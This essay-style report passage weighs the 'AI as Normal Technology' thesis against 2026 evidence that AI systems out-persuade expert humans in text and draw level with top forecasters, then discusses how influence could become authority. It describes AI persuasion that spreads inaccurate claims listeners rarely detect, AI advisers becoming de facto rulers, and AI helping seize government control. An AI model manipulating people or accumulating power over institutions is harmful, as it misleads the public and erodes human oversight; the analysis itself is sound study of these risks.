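In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They argue that species can't be ranked by intelligence on a single scale, so they reject the usual picture of superintelligence, in which AI climbs far above people on that scale. In their view, what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment and which this report earlier called power to act.

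Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans owe this power to technology, since people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors. They therefore count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

That claim is hard to disprove. A person with a chess engine can always play the engine's move, so the pair never has to do worse than the engine alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess the person can hardly do better than defer to the engine. An equal score would then be evidence only that the person had copied the engine's moves.

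"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The paper argues that machines far outplay people at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks require. In many other tasks, it argues, trained people are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random.

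The condition about self-interest matters. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an earlier test in which AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They thought such tests did not necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, since people often give to charity willingly.

### Persuading strangers by text

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In all, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, some with a person and some with an AI system, and nobody told them which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

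The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half and competed for bonuses of £1,000. They still lost to the AI systems by 6.0 points. Some then used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, which reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, lost by 5.9 points.

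In the fourth experiment, canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026 and offered those from the fourth experiment another £1. The table gives the effects compared with the control group.

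| Outcome | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, straight afterwards | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Donation, straight afterwards | 21p | 7p |
| Donation, about 4½ months later | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The opinion figures cover only people who answered the later survey. AI kept its lead, but most of its effect had gone.

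The contest suited AI in some ways. Canvassers usually work face to face, and here they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The paid participants were strangers, so nobody could draw on an existing relationship, as a friend or a family doctor could.

The results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because giving away £1 is the kind of test they had already called inconclusive. Their exact prediction may be difficult to test, since no ethics committee would approve an experiment in talking people into serious harm. But the reasoning behind it now looks weaker. If trained persuaders were generally close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, AI could not have tripled the effect of professional fundraisers. People may well resist more when their own interests are at stake, but that would be a specific effect of self-interest and would need separate evidence.

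### General capability or special training

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the systems' checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

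Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. The experiment does not prove that the claims themselves made the difference, because the restriction also changed the length and speed of messages. But it suggests that, at the same pace, AI argued no better than a well-prepared champion.

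Narayanan and Kapoor had believed that the limited speed of human thought didn't matter for most tasks. Speed was probably decisive in these conversations, so persuasion by text resembles chess more than they expected.

The same group had earlier studied what makes one model more persuasive than another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Training a model further after its main training increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. For example, a model that shifted opinion by 8 points would shift it by about 12 with the most effective training. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to each listener mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

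Persuasion therefore depends on both general capability and specific preparation. The 2026 contests used general-purpose models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, instructed to rely on information. This was enough to beat experts, presumably because these models know a great deal and write fluently. Among models that can already do this, training and instructions seem to matter more than size, so a general index of capability may be a poor guide to which model is most persuasive. This is expected, given how uneven AI abilities are.

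### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters state how likely an event is, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

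Some of the error measured by a Brier score is irreducible. Suppose an event really has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Nobody can expect to do better without more information. A forecaster who says 80 per cent can expect 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points raises the expected score by only 0.01. Small differences between average scores can therefore reflect real differences in skill, but detecting them takes many questions.

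How much forecasts can improve depends on the subject. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for instance by capping teams' salary spending. Nobody does this for elections or oil prices, although some are just as hard to predict.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found on its own benchmark that AI had probably matched superforecasters.

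On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and the price of a barrel of Brent crude oil. The organisers scored entrants on the difference between their forecasts and the correct answers, according to the Slovenian report *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* in Delo.

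A high rank in such a tournament can mislead because many entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, an AI system based on Claude ranked 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3 per cent, but it was also 33rd of the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The September win is more impressive because no human did better, however many questions they answered. Even so, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

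AI forecasters are usually ordinary language models with software that guides their research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It had read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7 per cent after five minutes. Speed again seems to be the main advantage. The forecaster who works with Preseen estimates that AI can do a week of the writer's research in half an hour.

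AI can also practise on past events. Developers give a model only the information that existed before an event, check its forecast against the result, change its instructions and try again. People who remember the result cannot practise this way. The method suits forecasting because a forecast seldom changes the event. It works less well for war or negotiation, where a decision changes what the other side does next, so historical records do not show what would have followed from a different choice.

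Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. AI has drawn level with people but not outperformed them, and the prediction was about geopolitics and allowed people to work in teams and use simple tools. The head of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, claims in *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI is at least competitive with teams, but his company sells AI forecasts. AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these. Conditional questions are more useful than ordinary ones to someone making a decision, because they concern the consequences of a choice.

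Narayanan and Kapoor defended the prediction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explaining that irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling makes elections easier to predict, and that advances in AI can improve human forecasters too. Both points are reasonable, but the second makes the prediction harder to test. If a team may consult the AI system it is competing against, it can copy the system's forecast and never lose. The prediction can fail only if the term "simple automated tools" excludes the best AI forecasters.

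That defence came before the results of 2026. It also included the more general reply that a new breakthrough should not make readers doubt the essay's main argument, which is about how slowly societies adopt technology. Neither a tournament nor an online experiment measures that. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that AI would be easier to control "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern", and there is now a good deal more evidence for that concern.

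### Influence and authority

Success in these contests brings influence, the ability to change what people believe or choose. A persuader has to convince each person, and in the experiments most of the effect on opinion disappeared within a year. Authority, by contrast, is an accepted right to decide. People often comply with it even when they disagree, as taxpayers do with a tax inspector. Holding office also requires trust, legitimacy and resources, which is why Patel attributes power mainly to authority and trust.

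Selling an AI system's forecasts likewise gives the system no right to make decisions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and another forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. Juliette Kayyem, a security expert quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, wants predictive tools to inform her decisions but not make them, so that a person remains responsible.

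However, people can use influence to get authority and resources, and good forecasts can bring in money. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The money went to the founder rather than the software, and the return was one of the best in the site's history, so it is a poor guide to what others could expect.

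Persuasion can put someone in office, where they may stay for years after the persuasion has worn off. Suppose a candidate is behind by 49.6 per cent to 50.4. If 5 per cent of voters have a long conversation with an AI system and one in ten of them switches to this candidate, half a per cent of all voters change sides and the candidate wins by 50.1 to 49.9.

The difficulty is getting 5 per cent of voters to have the conversation. The policy discussions in the experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend so long without payment. They add that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. The other candidate could use the same system. In that case, the researchers suggest, power might go to the companies that build the systems, because those companies can decide which positions their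 models will argue for. If persuasive AI became cheap, it could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

An AI system can also gain power without holding office by giving advice. A minister who always follows its recommendations still has the authority, but the system determines much of what the government does. This resembles Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI advisers end up as the real rulers. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that a person who has to approve every AI decision may become a rubber stamp. They recommend audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access. Access limits can stop a system from acting without permission, but they cannot make a minister question advice that has nearly always been right.

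### Why institutions are hard to outthink

Even a very capable adviser might find that governments work differently from tournaments. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell observes that Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists, make few specific arguments about AI's social and political effects. He and Cosma Shalizi, whose criticism of *g* was discussed earlier, try to supply some in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

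Farrell and Shalizi describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as ways for people with limited minds to handle more information than any of them could alone. Each works by simplifying. For example, a buyer can learn from the price of copper that it has become scarce without learning why. Language models also simplify, by summarising patterns in an enormous amount of human writing. Farrell and Shalizi therefore regard AI as another social technology, which will change existing institutions and cause new problems in them, rather than a superior mind that will replace them.

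They mainly argue against the idea that a single AI system could do all the work of a bureaucracy. They object that officials have to balance goals that have no common unit. During the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and people's livelihoods depended on the balance it chose. A more intelligent official might have foreseen the effects of each option more accurately, but no calculation could have determined how much weight to give each goal.

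Officials also coordinate a great deal by adjusting to one another without orders from the top, and they have interests of their own. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and some officials manipulated the figures in response. If the leaders used a language model to assess those officials instead, the officials could have their staff write documents that led the model to rate them favourably. Bad information can make a central government fail, however intelligent it is. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

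These are good reasons to doubt that AI could govern well simply by being more intelligent than officials, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could help someone take control of a government. A conflict can have a winner even when it has no correct solution, and Farrell and Shalizi expect rival factions to use AI against one another. They think nobody yet knows whether AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule. Taking control of an institution may not require understanding it. Pizarro knew little about the Inca empire, but he could use its administration while he held the emperor captive.
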